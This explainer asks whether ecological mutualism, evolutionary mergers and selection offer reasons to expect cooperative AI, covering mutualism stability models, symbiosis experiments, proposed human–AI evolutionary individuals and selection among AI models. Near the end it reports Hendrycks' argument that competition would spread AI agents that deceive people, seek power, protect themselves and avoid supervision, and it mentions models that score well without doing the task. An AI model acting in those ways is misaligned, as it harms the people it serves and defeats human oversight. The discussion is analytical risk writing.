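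The claim that trees look after each other can't be used this way. Its strongest form, that parent trees feed their offspring through the network, has no published field evidence, and the weaker forms have no established mechanism. Without a mechanism, there are no causal conditions to check for in AI, so the analogy fails. Further research may find that a fungus carries useful amounts of carbon from one tree to another, but researchers would still need to find out what the fungus gains and whether the donor tree could have withheld the carbon.

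## Does cooperation make an ecosystem stable?

Plants and fungi have traded for a very long time, but that alone doesn't show that cooperation is stable. *Attractor Basins*, the essay that forecasts a benevolent superintelligence, makes a broader claim, that cooperation is a "convergent attractor" for complex systems in general. Ecologists have argued for half a century about what makes communities of species stable, and they use the word in different ways. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) reviews eight formal notions of stability. Three looser meanings matter most for arguments about AI.

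### Three meanings of stability

A community can be stable in the sense that it returns to its former state after a disturbance. A meadow is stable in this sense if drought halves its clover and the clover grows back over the next few years. A community can also be stable in the sense that its species persist for a long time. In evolutionary biology, a mutualism is stable if cheaters cannot spread in it.

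A community can have one kind of stability and lack the others. Predator and prey populations may cycle indefinitely without either species dying out. A meadow may recover quickly from each drought but lose half its species when the climate warms permanently. The clover in the fertilised Michigan plots might have recovered from repeated droughts while the bacteria in its roots were evolving into worse partners.

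Because one word covers all three meanings, an argument can shift from one to another. The age of mutualisms is evidence that they persist, but someone might call them stable for that reason and then conclude that a partner that began to exploit the other would soon have to stop. That conclusion requires resistance to cheaters, which depends on safeguards such as sanctions and partner choice. Great age also doesn't show that a partnership would recover from a shock, since it may never have faced one severe enough to test it.

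### Two species that help each other

The simplest model of mutualism dates from 1935. In it, each of two species would settle at a population of 1 if it lived alone (the unit might be a thousand plants per hectare), and each unit of one species raises the population the other can sustain by *a* units. If the populations are *x* and *y*, the growth rate per head is proportional to 1 − *x* + *ay* for the first species and 1 − *y* + *ax* for the second. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (2025) lists this among several models in which the benefit increases linearly with the partner's population.

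The populations stop changing when both expressions equal zero. The species are alike, so they settle at the same number *N*, which must satisfy *N* = 1 + *aN*. Therefore

*N* = 1/(1 − *a*)

At *a* = 0.5, each species settles at a population of 2, twice what it would reach alone. The first unit of one species supports an extra 0.5 of its partner, which supports an extra 0.25 in return, and the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 2. At *a* = 0.9 the gains shrink much more slowly, and the total is 10. At *a* = 1 they don't shrink at all, so both populations grow without limit. The theorist Robert May called this outcome "an orgy of mutual benefaction", a phrase that *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (2013) repeats.

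Even below that limit, strong cooperation makes the populations sensitive to small changes in conditions. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.51 increases each population by 2 per cent, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 increases each by 11 per cent. The limit is lower when a species has more partners. In the many-species version in *Local equations for the generalized Lotka-Volterra model on sparse asymmetric graphs* (2025), a species with three equally helpful partners reaches it when each partner's help is one third.

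No real population grows forever, partly because the benefits of a partner level off. A bee can visit only so many flowers in a day, and a flower needs only so many visits. Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, reviewed some 90 years of two-species models and found that those in which benefits level off agree that partners coexist stably when both are numerous. These models also predict that if at least one partner can't live without the other, the system can collapse when one population is below the size needed to support its partner, even if that partner starts out abundant.

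Something similar happens in the laboratory. In *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024) grew a community of six microbial species relevant to the human respiratory tract. The community had four alternative stable states under the same external conditions, each dominated by a different species. They attribute this partly to cooperative growth, in which microbes grow better when more of them are present.

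### A hundred species

Many ecologists once expected communities with more species and more links between them to be steadier, because a disturbance would have more paths along which to disperse. In 1972 May tested this idea mathematically. He considered a community at equilibrium and asked whether a small disturbance would die away or grow. His answer depends on four quantities:

- *S* is the number of species.
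- *C*, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another.
- σ is the typical strength of an effect (its standard deviation), where helpful and harmful effects are equally likely.
- *d* is self-limitation, the strength with which each species returns to its own equilibrium when the others stay fixed.

One can break any small disturbance down into patterns, such as "these species up, those down", each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. Mathematicians call these rates eigenvalues. The community recovers only if every pattern shrinks. In a large random community, this is almost certain when

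σ√(*SC*) < *d*

and almost impossible when the left side is larger than *d*. Take 100 species, a connectance of 0.1, a strength of 0.3 and self-limitation of 1. Each species then feels the effects of about ten others, and the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. The community is stable, but only just, and twelve more species would make it unstable.

May's communities contain every kind of interaction, so help and harm largely cancel out. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out what happens when all the interactions are of one kind. If every effect is helpful, nothing cancels, and what matters is the total help a species receives. For strengths that follow a bell curve, the average size of an effect is about 0.8σ, and the criterion becomes

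0.8σ(*S* − 1)*C* < *d*

With the same numbers as before, the left side is about 2.4, so the community is unstable. It could contain at most 42 species before losing its stability. Their formulas give these values for other kinds of community:

| Interactions among the 100 species | Value to compare with *d* = 1 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| All predator and prey | 0.34 | Yes |
| Random | 0.95 | Yes |
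| All competitive | 1.50 | No |
| Half competitive, half mutualistic | 1.55 | No |
| All mutualistic | 2.37 | No |

Predator-prey relationships recover best from small disturbances because the two species' effects on each other oppose any change. More hares feed more lynxes, which then eat more hares. Between mutualists, an increase in one species raises the other, which raises the first again, and a decrease spreads in the same way. Competition can also reinforce a change, since a declining species leaves more room for its rival, which then reduces it further. If recovery from small disturbances were all people wanted from their relationship with AI, predation would be the best model in nature.

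Lewi Stone, a mathematical biologist, objects that these calculations leave out the effect of cooperation on population size. In the standard equations, a species' total growth is its growth per head multiplied by its population. Mutualists have larger populations, so they should respond faster to a disturbance. In *The stability of mutualism*, Stone (2020) simulated communities of ten species and sharply reduced the population of one. That species recovered much faster when all the species helped each other than when help and harm were equally common.

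The two-species model makes the disagreement clear. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and a shock reduces both populations by the same amount. If we ignore population size, the shock fades at a rate of 1 − *a*, or 0.1. But each species has a population of 10, and multiplying by 10 gives a rate of 1, the same as for a species living alone. Any imbalance between the two species fades at a rate of 19. Stone therefore seems to be right that when an equilibrium exists, cooperation need not slow the return to it and can speed it up.

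The equilibrium has to exist, however. In Stone's model, when all interactions have their average strength *m*, each of *n* species has a population of

1/[1 − (*n* − 1)*mCP*]

where *P* is the proportion of interacting pairs that help each other. With two species that always interact and always help, this reduces to 1/(1 − *a*). For the hundred mutualists above, (*n* − 1)*mCP* is 2.37, and the formula gives a negative population, which means that there is no equilibrium to return to. Stone also notes that too many mutualistic interactions make populations explode. He and Allesina and Tang therefore disagree about what cooperation does below a certain limit, but in both treatments there is a limit, and it is the same one in this example.

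### Competition in the gut

Many of the microbes in the human gut benefit their host, and the community as a whole can stay much the same for long periods. *The ecology of the microbiome* (Coyte, Schluter and Foster, 2015) presents a mathematical theory of such communities. In this theory, networks of cooperating microbes can be efficient but are often unstable, because species that depend on each other also decline together. A host can therefore benefit when its microbes compete, provided that the competition dampens the feedback between cooperating species.

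This is consistent with the table, even though a purely competitive community is also unstable there. The question for the gut is about replacing some of the cooperation with competition, and a half-and-half mixture has a lower value (1.55) than pure mutualism (2.37). Weakening the interactions also helps. Coyte and colleagues analysed several ways a host might do this, including suppressing microbes with its immune system, keeping them apart in space and feeding them. Microbes that get food from the host depend less on one another.

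Stone makes the same objection to this work as to Allesina and Tang's, that it leaves out the effect of cooperation on population size. The theory has some observational support. *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, a 2025 review, reports that cooperation between species appears to be relatively rare in systems like the human microbiome, as the theory suggests it should be. It also warns that such models are less useful for predicting how any particular community will behave.

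A stable community of microbes may not help its host, because a strain that helps can still lose out to its rivals, as with rhizobia. *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (Foster, Schluter and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation of two strains growing on a gut lining, in which the strain that grew only 1 per cent faster displaced the other within days. They argue that microbes are helpful largely because hosts have evolved to control them. A host is well placed to do this because it can influence all its microbes at once, while no single strain among hundreds has much influence over the host.

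This suggests designing institutions for AI so that systems don't depend too heavily on each other and some party has the means to control the whole. It gives less support to the forecast that good relations will arise unaided, because hosts evolved control over their microbes when those that controlled them well left more descendants, whereas people would have to build such control over AI themselves.

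### Flowers and their pollinators

Research on pollination has often suggested that cooperation does help stability. Some bees visit many kinds of flower and others only a few, and the choosier bees usually visit flowers that the less choosy ones also visit. Ecologists call a network with this pattern nested. In 2009 Ugo Bastolla and colleagues reported that nested networks reduce competition between species and allow more of them to coexist.

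Their explanation starts from the competition between plants for resources such as light and water. Clover and thyme, for example, may grow in the same field and share a species of bee. When the clover flourishes, it takes space from the thyme, but it also feeds more bees, which then pollinate more thyme. The extra pollination offsets some of the harm. The harm that remains is the effective competition between the two plants, and the lower it is, the more species can live together. In a nested network, plants share many pollinators, so this offsetting is common.

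Two members of the team, Pascual-García and Bastolla, wrote in *Mutualism supports biodiversity when the direct competition is weak* (2017) that their earlier conclusion about nested networks "is not valid in general". They simulated 125 networks of plants and animals, randomly changed the growth rates of all the species, and recorded how large the change had to be for at least one species to die out in half of the runs. Mutualism tended to make the community more robust when competition between species was 5 per cent as strong as competition within a species, but more fragile when it was 23 per cent as strong.

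The help from shared pollinators outweighs the extra competition only while direct competition is below a critical level, which depends on the network. If every animal visits every plant, mutualism always reduces effective competition. In a sparser network, a plant can suffer from competition with a flourishing neighbour without sharing the pollinators that the neighbour supports. Pascual-García and Bastolla calculated the critical level for 59 real pollination networks and found that it was almost always higher than in random networks with the same number of links. This partly supports the original claim, since real networks seem to be better arranged than chance for mutualism to support diversity. Similarly, in a separate model from *The joint influence of competition and mutualism* (2018), more species survived strong competition when mutualism was weaker.

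### Why the studies disagree

The studies that find mutualism destabilizing mostly test whether a small disturbance dies away, which is stability in the first sense. Bastolla and colleagues asked how many species could coexist, which is closer to the second. Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte (2014), in *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems*, argued for the second approach because work on the first had not produced a unified answer. They use the term "structural stability" for how far conditions can change before species die out.

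The distinction explains how nested networks can look good by one measure and bad by another. Allesina and Tang found that nesting made mutualistic communities even less likely to recover from a small disturbance. In one set of their simulations, the largest community with at least an even chance of stability had 41 species when the links were random and 28 when they were nested. *Nested species interactions promote feasibility over stability* cites research that links nesting both to lower stability of this kind and to a greater chance that the community persists.

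Allesina and Tang's mutualistic communities have no competition, so mutualism has no harm to offset, but in the pollination models, plants compete with plants and animals with animals, and the benefits of mutualism level off. Nesting also does badly in Allesina and Tang's comparison because they make every link equally strong on average, so a species with many partners receives a lot of help in total. In an earlier version of the paper, Allesina and Tang (2011) acknowledged that species with many partners typically have weaker links in nature.

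### Cooperation as an end state

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby starting points. The equations for cooperating species can have one attractor, several, or none if the populations grow without limit. Equations for predators and prey can have attractors too. Stability describes what happens to the whole community over time, and knowing that its species benefit each other is not enough to establish it. A stable community may also contain very little cooperation.

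In all these community models, the researcher decides at the start which species help and which harm each other, so a predator cannot become a partner. The models can show whether a cooperative community would last, but not whether other communities tend to become cooperative, which is another problem for the forecast that complex systems end up cooperating.

One could try to close this gap by supposing that unstable communities fall apart and stable ones remain, so that stable kinds of relationship become more common. Allesina and Tang suggest something similar, but they use it to explain why so many species eat each other. If Stone is right about population size, this process would eliminate fewer mutualistic relationships, at least where mutualism is weak enough for an equilibrium to exist, but it still wouldn't lead specifically to cooperation.

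A defender of the forecast could reply that "attractor" refers to a tendency in evolution, and that ecosystems are the wrong place to look for it. Ecosystems do not reproduce as wholes, so selection is more likely to favour cooperation in the few cases where separate organisms have merged into one.

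## Could humans and AI merge as once-separate organisms did?

Nearly every cell in a human, an oak or a mushroom contains mitochondria, small structures that release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another kind of microbe well over a billion years ago. In people and oaks, neither the mitochondria nor the host cell can now reproduce without the other. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality, in which parts that once reproduced separately evolve into a new unit of selection.

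Selection acts on collectives, as on single organisms, only if they vary, pass their differences on and leave unequal numbers of offspring. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions. They send out swarms that found new colonies, which resemble the old one because they descend from the same queen. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that human societies do not meet the conditions. One society may expand and displace another without producing offspring societies, which he compares to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain.

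### Relatives and strangers

Biologists call an evolutionary transition "fraternal" when it unites relatives, such as the cells of a body, which descend from one fertilised egg and stay together. They call it "egalitarian" when it unites unrelated organisms, as when the ancestor of mitochondria began living inside another microbe. Despite the name, the mitochondrion has lost most of its genes and works under the control of the cell's nucleus.

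Unions between relatives and unions between unrelated organisms face different obstacles. Relatives have little reason to compete because they already share genes, but it is hard to explain how a clump of cells came to reproduce as a clump. Unrelated organisms can already reproduce separately, and the difficulty is getting them to do it together. A union of people and AI systems would be of the second kind.

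Related cells seem to unite much more easily than unrelated ones. According to Nautilus' *The unique merger that made you and ewe and yew*, single cells have formed many-celled creatures dozens of times, while the complex cell with a nucleus and mitochondria arose only once in more than 3 billion years. Researchers at IRB Barcelona, a biomedical institute, now doubt that a single encounter produced the complex cell. They describe a gradual process that lasted millions of years and to which several kinds of bacteria contributed.

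Separate organisms have also joined successfully in cases other than the complex cell. Plants acquired chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, in a similar way, and many insects depend on bacteria they inherit from their mothers. But the merger that produced the complex cell, the most famous case, happened only once, so it is a poor basis for predicting how often such mergers will happen.

### What ties the parts together

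The strongest tie between partners is joint reproduction. A mitochondrion's descendants live only in the descendants of its cell, so a mitochondrion that kills its cell also ends its own line. This is the most extreme form of partner fidelity, which weakens when unrelated symbionts share a host. Merged organisms have two common ways of keeping such rivals out.

One safeguard is inheritance through a single parent. In most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. If they came from both parents, two unrelated lineages would compete inside every cell, and the one that copied itself faster could win even if it released less energy. Rainey notes that this conflict would harm the offspring and leave nothing to stop harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading.

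The other is a single-cell stage in the life cycle. Suppose one cell in a body mutates so that it keeps dividing but does no work. If new bodies grew from random handfuls of cells, the mutant would often travel with working cells and live off them in each generation. When every body starts from one cell, a body that grows from the mutant contains only mutants. It has no working cells to live off, so it fails and the mutation disappears with it.

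Policing deals with some of the conflict that remains. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. In the human body, cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't.

These safeguards took time to evolve, and selection could not have favoured groups that were better at reproducing until groups could reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first cause groups to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines microbes that form mats around reeds at the surface of a pond. Each mat eventually grows too heavy and collapses, and a cell from a surviving mat drifts to the empty reed and starts a new one. The mats now have parents and offspring, although the microbes have not evolved any way to reproduce as groups.

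An experiment that Rainey reports shows that a rule imposed from outside can keep a community mixed. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were identical apart from a fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used samples from each survivor to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to yellow, which indicated an even mixture, both types persisted.

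The red and green bacteria did nothing for each other, and only the selection rule kept them together. The experimenters also chose which mixture to select for, and could have chosen almost any.

### Changing how a symbiont spreads

If partners help each other because they share a future, they should become harmful when their futures are separated. Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox tested this in 2006 with jellyfish and the algae that live in their tissues and feed them. In one treatment the algae passed only from parent jellyfish to offspring, and in the other they had to spread to new hosts through the water. The algae that spread through the water evolved to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and to leave in greater numbers, and their hosts grew and reproduced less.

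Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, found the same pattern in bacteria that live inside amoebae. When the bacteria could survive only by reaching a new host, they became more infectious and did more damage. Much of the change came from switching existing genes on or off.

How symbionts reach a host may matter less in itself than these experiments suggest. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* presents models in which the route affects cooperation mainly by changing how closely related the symbionts in each host are. A single clone caught from outside could therefore be more helpful than a mixture of inherited strains.

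*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. The researchers grew bacteria with a virus that made them grow better under the laboratory conditions. In some treatments they added uninfected bacteria at each of 20 transfers, up to half of the population, which gave the virus many chances to spread by infection. The mutualism survived, but when the researchers put the evolved viruses into the original strain of bacteria, those bacteria did worse. The viruses had apparently become more harmful while the bacteria living with them had evolved to tolerate them. A partnership can therefore look healthy even though one side has become more dangerous to partners that haven't adapted to it.

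By contrast, forcing two rivals to live together can bring them close to merging. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes how Sachs and James Bull made two viruses, f1 and IKe, share bacterial hosts for 50 rounds. At first, this harmed both viruses. By the end, f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as before and IKe 1,000 times as many, and the two genomes were often packed in the same protein shell. The partners had also given up different things, with IKe losing the ability to make its own shell.

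### Conflict inside merged individuals

A shared future reduces conflict without ending it. Cancer begins when a cell keeps dividing despite signals that would normally stop it. Its descendants outgrow neighbouring cells, and selection within the body favours them even as they kill it. The biologist Athena Aktipis, a guest on the podcast episode Eagleman (2026), *Can Evolution Teach AI?*, studies cancer as a form of cellular cheating. Roughly one person in five develops cancer, even though relatedness between the body's cells is close to 1 and bodies have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve defences. Yet *Attractor Basins*, the essay that forecasts a benevolent superintelligence, treats cancer as an exceptional breakdown of cooperation.

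A tumour normally dies with its host, which limits how far it can evolve. A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading between hosts, including one that dogs pass on during mating, one found in Tasmanian devils, and several in clams and other shellfish. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that these cancers came from their hosts' own tissues and became independent lineages that live at the hosts' expense. By analogy, AI would not necessarily serve human interests just because humans made it.

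In many plants, the mitochondria themselves cause a conflict. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. Suppose a plant bears 10 seeds and fathers another 10 through its pollen. If a mutation in its mitochondria stops the plant from making pollen, the resources it saves might let it bear 12 seeds. The mitochondria then reach 12 offspring instead of 10, so the mutation spreads.

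Genes in the nucleus spread less when the pollen fails. Each has an even chance of entering any seed that the plant bears or fathers, so on average it passes on 10 copies when the plant is fertile (half of 20 seeds) and only 6 when the pollen fails (half of 12). Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore the pollen, and such genes have evolved in many species. Inheritance through one parent prevents conflict between mitochondria from different parents, but it also creates this conflict between the mitochondria and the nucleus, which continues more than a billion years after the merger.

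### Three routes to a human–AI individual

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, another evolutionary biologist, asked in the journal *PNAS* whether people and AI could become a single unit of selection. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they receive. People train AI systems, the systems change how people behave, and people who rely on them for memory and decisions find it harder to do without them. In the union Rainey and Hochberg imagine, people would supply energy and reproduction, and AI would be the informational hub.

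The AI that Rainey and Hochberg describe need not copy itself. It is a diffuse system, spread around the world, that persists and modifies its own code in response to feedback (opening paragraphs, reprinted in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). When the complex cell originated, by contrast, both partners were already reproducing.

Rainey's 2026 paper distinguishes three ways humans and AI might merge. The union would be a new individual only if the human–AI combinations themselves reproduced and passed on their differences.

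| Route | What reproduces | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI that does not reproduce | People only | No. AI may affect who has more children, but human–AI combinations leave no offspring |
| Replicating AI lineages in partnership with people | People and AI, each in its own way | Only if the two come to reproduce together |
| AI inherited as part of human development | The combination of a person and an AI system | Yes, if the combinations differ in ways that pass to children and affect how many children people have |

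Rainey says current language models broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, a process that resembles the inheritance of acquired traits more than natural selection. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they use a particular AI system. People's fitness would then depend on the system, but the system still would not reproduce with them.

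The interests of replicating AI lineages could diverge from ours, so cooperating with them would require the same safeguards as cooperation between other unrelated partners, such as sanctions or partner choice. Rainey compares the result to a mutualism in which each side keeps some independence. Whether AI lineages evolve this way is a separate dispute.

The clearest candidate is inherited AI, in which each child receives a copy of the AI system its parents used, including whatever the system has learned from them. A rule requiring this would be enough, without putting anything into human genes. Parents already hand down phones with their applications and data. In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

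A government could adopt the rule soon, but its evolutionary effects would be slow. Suppose that 1 per cent of families have an AI system that leads them to raise 5 per cent more children than others, and that every child inherits it. Such families would take about 94 generations to reach half of the total, or more than 2,300 years at 25 years per generation. Even if they raised 50 per cent more children, it would take about 280 years. People may come to depend on AI much faster, but through habit and convenience rather than selection on human–AI combinations.

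The inheritance is also weak at present. A child's phone runs much the same models as everyone else's, and a developer's update reaches millions of families at once, removing some of the differences between families that selection would need. A rule like Rainey's would have to preserve those differences for generations, but AI models go out of date within months.

Businesses could change faster, because they can quickly replace employees who do not fit, without waiting for a human generation to pass. They vary and compete, but they do not normally leave offspring that resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system that could be copied to a new site and recruit staff there. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI that copied themselves most reliably,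 and the firms would probably select and keep people who complied with the system's decisions. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also focuses on organisations, and considers it unclear how individual people and replicating AI lineages could go through such a transition.

*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes the three routes as a thought experiment about how one could recognise such a transition, and Rainey does not forecast any of this.

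### The symbiogenesis working group

Other researchers want to use the idea to guide policy. On 17 and 18 September 2026 the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, held a working group on symbiogenesis, the creation of new forms of life by combining existing organisms. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that the group included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists and a historian of science fiction. The group plans a position paper, and members are seeking funds to study mixed human–AI systems that they call "centaurs". James Evans of the University of Chicago, one of the organisers, called the approach a promising way to revive "classic and increasingly stale perspectives on understanding and regulating AI".

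Google paid part of the cost, and two of the four organisers work there. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in the view that AI is becoming part of us. This does not make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to read the position paper carefully for mechanisms. The institute's report gives both the complex cell and many-celled bodies as examples of symbiogenesis. But the cells in a body are related to each other, so the success of such bodies is little evidence that unrelated organisms can merge.

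### Have genes already solved the alignment problem?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests that the relationship between people and superintelligent AI will roughly resemble the one between an animal's genes and its brain. Genes cannot perceive anything or respond to events as a brain can, yet most animals behave in ways that spread their genes. In his view, AI researchers might therefore learn from how evolution shaped brains to serve much simpler genes.

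The mechanism he describes works through reward. A brain learns to repeat whatever it finds rewarding, and genes influence what it finds rewarding. If a fish's brain treats swimming towards large teeth as a reward, the fish gets better at it until a predator eats it, and the genes that built that brain are lost. In a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, artificial creatures had one neural network that chose actions and another that evaluated whether a situation was good or bad. Their world contained food, predators and obstacles but no rewards. Over many generations, selection produced creatures whose evaluations led them to learn useful behaviour.

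Miller does not find this very reassuring. Evolution succeeded through an enormous number of failures, and the animals alive today descend from the few that happened to have suitable rewards. He thinks people will get far fewer attempts with superintelligence. He also notes that animals have many specialised drives, such as those for food, mates and safety, which he takes as a reason to distrust any plan to align AI with one master goal.

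The number of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because evolution also solves easy problems by trial and error. The bigger difficulty is that the mechanism depends on a shared future. A brain has no descendants except through the genes in its body, so brains that keep those genes from being passed on disappear. An AI system that harms people does not necessarily disappear, and people can copy it whether or not its users have children. Developers do discard models that behave badly in tests, which is a kind of selection, but it works only as far as the tests predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

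It is also doubtful that genes have solved the alignment problem. For most of human history, people who enjoyed sex and cared for the resulting babies left plenty of descendants. With reliable contraception, many people now enjoy sex and choose to have few children or none. The drives that genes produced stopped working once brains were clever enough to separate sex from reproduction, whereas alignment requires motives that hold up in new situations. Few people regret this outcome, but Miller's comparison puts humans in the position of the genes, so a similar failure with AI would be at our expense.

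### Who would be in charge?

Even if people and AI merged and the union lasted, it could be one that nobody would have chosen. In every known transition, the parts lost much of their independence. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in a body leave no descendants beyond it. The skin continually sheds dead cells, and the body is healthier for it. A union can therefore be stable and evolutionarily fit while doing terrible harm to its members. Such harm is no objection to a union of cells, because they have no lives of their own to regret, but it is an objection to a union that includes people.

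People would not necessarily control the union, either. The microbe that gave rise to the nucleus became the cell's control centre, while its partner became the mitochondria, which supply energy. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Selection on the union would favour whichever part was best placed to coordinate it.

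Hochberg is calmer and says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many great transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable forms of life. This is true of the new forms of life, but the objection is about what happens to the parts. Rainey himself calls the prospect of people forming a colony with a single reproducing line, as bees do, "truly horrific". The whole might not even have a mind that could enjoy the benefits. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI unit of selection would need some further kind of organisation to be a single thinking individual as well.

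Rainey and Hochberg reply that the outcome is not fixed and depends less on the technology than on how governments and institutions manage people's relationship with it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they want people to study past transitions in order to steer this one toward cooperation that preserves human agency. Humans differ in this respect from the ancient microbes, which could not foresee where their association would lead.

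Governance also poses a danger. Inherited AI would need a rule for what parents pass to their children, and Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could use that rule to spread algorithms that serve its own goals. Whoever controlled the rule could decide what kind of human-AI union survived, like the experimenters who selected for yellow.

Timing also limits what governments can do. In models that Rainey cites, two types of cell that began under a rule imposed from outside evolved interactions that kept offspring communities similar to their parents, even after the rule was removed. If human–AI unions behaved the same way, a government could prevent one by never tying AI to reproduction. It might undo one by repealing a rule that did so early on, but repeal would achieve less the longer the rule had been in force.

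## Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Sanctions make rhizobia more helpful by changing which strains leave descendants. People can stop using an AI system that serves them badly, but whether this makes later systems more helpful depends on how those systems are produced. If AI lineages vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates, sanctions and partner choice could work on them much as they work on bacteria, though cheaters could then evolve among them too. Otherwise these mechanisms can apply only indirectly, for example if AI systems adjust to how people treat them, as cleaner fish adjust to their clients.

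### Variation, heredity and reproduction

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. None of these conditions refers to genes or living cells. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three.

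Models already vary because companies train them on different data and customers fine-tune them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. But copying a model adds no variation. A company that runs a model on 10,000 machines uses the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) on all of them, so selection among those copies could change nothing.

Heredity among AI systems can be strong or weak. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent's weights. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, so it can pick up behaviour without inheriting weights. Even developers who start from scratch reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before. Hendrycks counts all of this as heredity, because the mathematics of selection requires only that successive versions resemble each other.

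The closeness of the resemblance still affects how much selection can achieve. Animal breeders estimate the improvement in one generation as

*R* = *h*²*S*

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and *h*², the heritability, is the proportion of that advantage that their offspring keep. Suppose that developers build only on models that score 10 points above average for honesty. If the successors keep 90 per cent of the advantage, average honesty rises by 9 points. If a redesign preserves only a tenth of it, the same choice of parents raises honesty by 1 point.

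Reproduction is the hardest of Lewontin's three conditions to measure. Fitness depends on descendants, so a model's popularity adds to its fitness only by influencing what people build next. A chatbot with millions of users may leave no descendants if its maker trains the next one from scratch, while a little-used model whose weights anyone can download may be the ancestor of hundreds of others. Popularity often does influence what people build, because companies continue the lines that sell and retire the rest. AI systems therefore meet all three conditions, at least to some degree.

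### Training is a different process

*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) describes training as "hyper-accelerated, data-driven evolution" rather than learning. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program measures a model's errors on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce them, makes those changes and repeats the process with new examples. This is not natural selection in Lewontin's sense, because it changes a single model that has no rivals within the run and leaves no offspring. Like natural selection, though, it produces complex abilities that nobody designed in detail.

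Gradient descent and selection among models can favour different traits. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the measured error, whether or not it would help the model spread. If flattery won a model more customers, selection among models could favour it, but gradient descent would do so only if the training examples or ratings rewarded it. AI could be unsafe even if natural selection did not act on it, because training can also produce bad behaviour unrelated to reproduction, such as finding a way to score well without doing the task.

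*evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stored copies of an AI system's code are subject to selection, whatever algorithm produced the code. This is true of anything that people or machines copy, but the claim does not specify what determines which copies last.

| Process | What changes | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent in one training run | The weights of a single model | Whether they reduce the error that developers measure |
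| Selection by developers | Which models developers keep and build on | Tests and commercial judgement |
| Selection by users and markets | Which models spread and get successors | What many separate people buy, download or adapt |
| Unsupervised self-copying | Which variants become common | How well each variant copies itself and survives |

Selection by developers can run automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, starts with a program that writes code. It has a language model produce a modified version, tests that version on programming problems and builds on the successes. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, but people chose the test problems.

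*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment closer to unsupervised self-copying. A language model reproduced itself with inherited variations, and selection made it better at doing so. It still relied on its surroundings to run and train it, as a virus relies on its host cell. Most mutations were lethal, and a lineage that came to copy itself perfectly would stop evolving. Natural selection can therefore act on a language model, but it is less clear whether and in which direction selection will shape the models people depend on.

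### The case for expecting selfish AI

Hendrycks expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to favour AI that works against human interests. One firm might tell the AI agent running its business never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the same options and more, so it does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. The rival then grows, and other firms copy its agent. Firms also cut back on supervision when nothing has gone wrong for a while, because supervision takes time. Hendrycks argues that agents that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves would spread this way even if some developers built altruistic ones.

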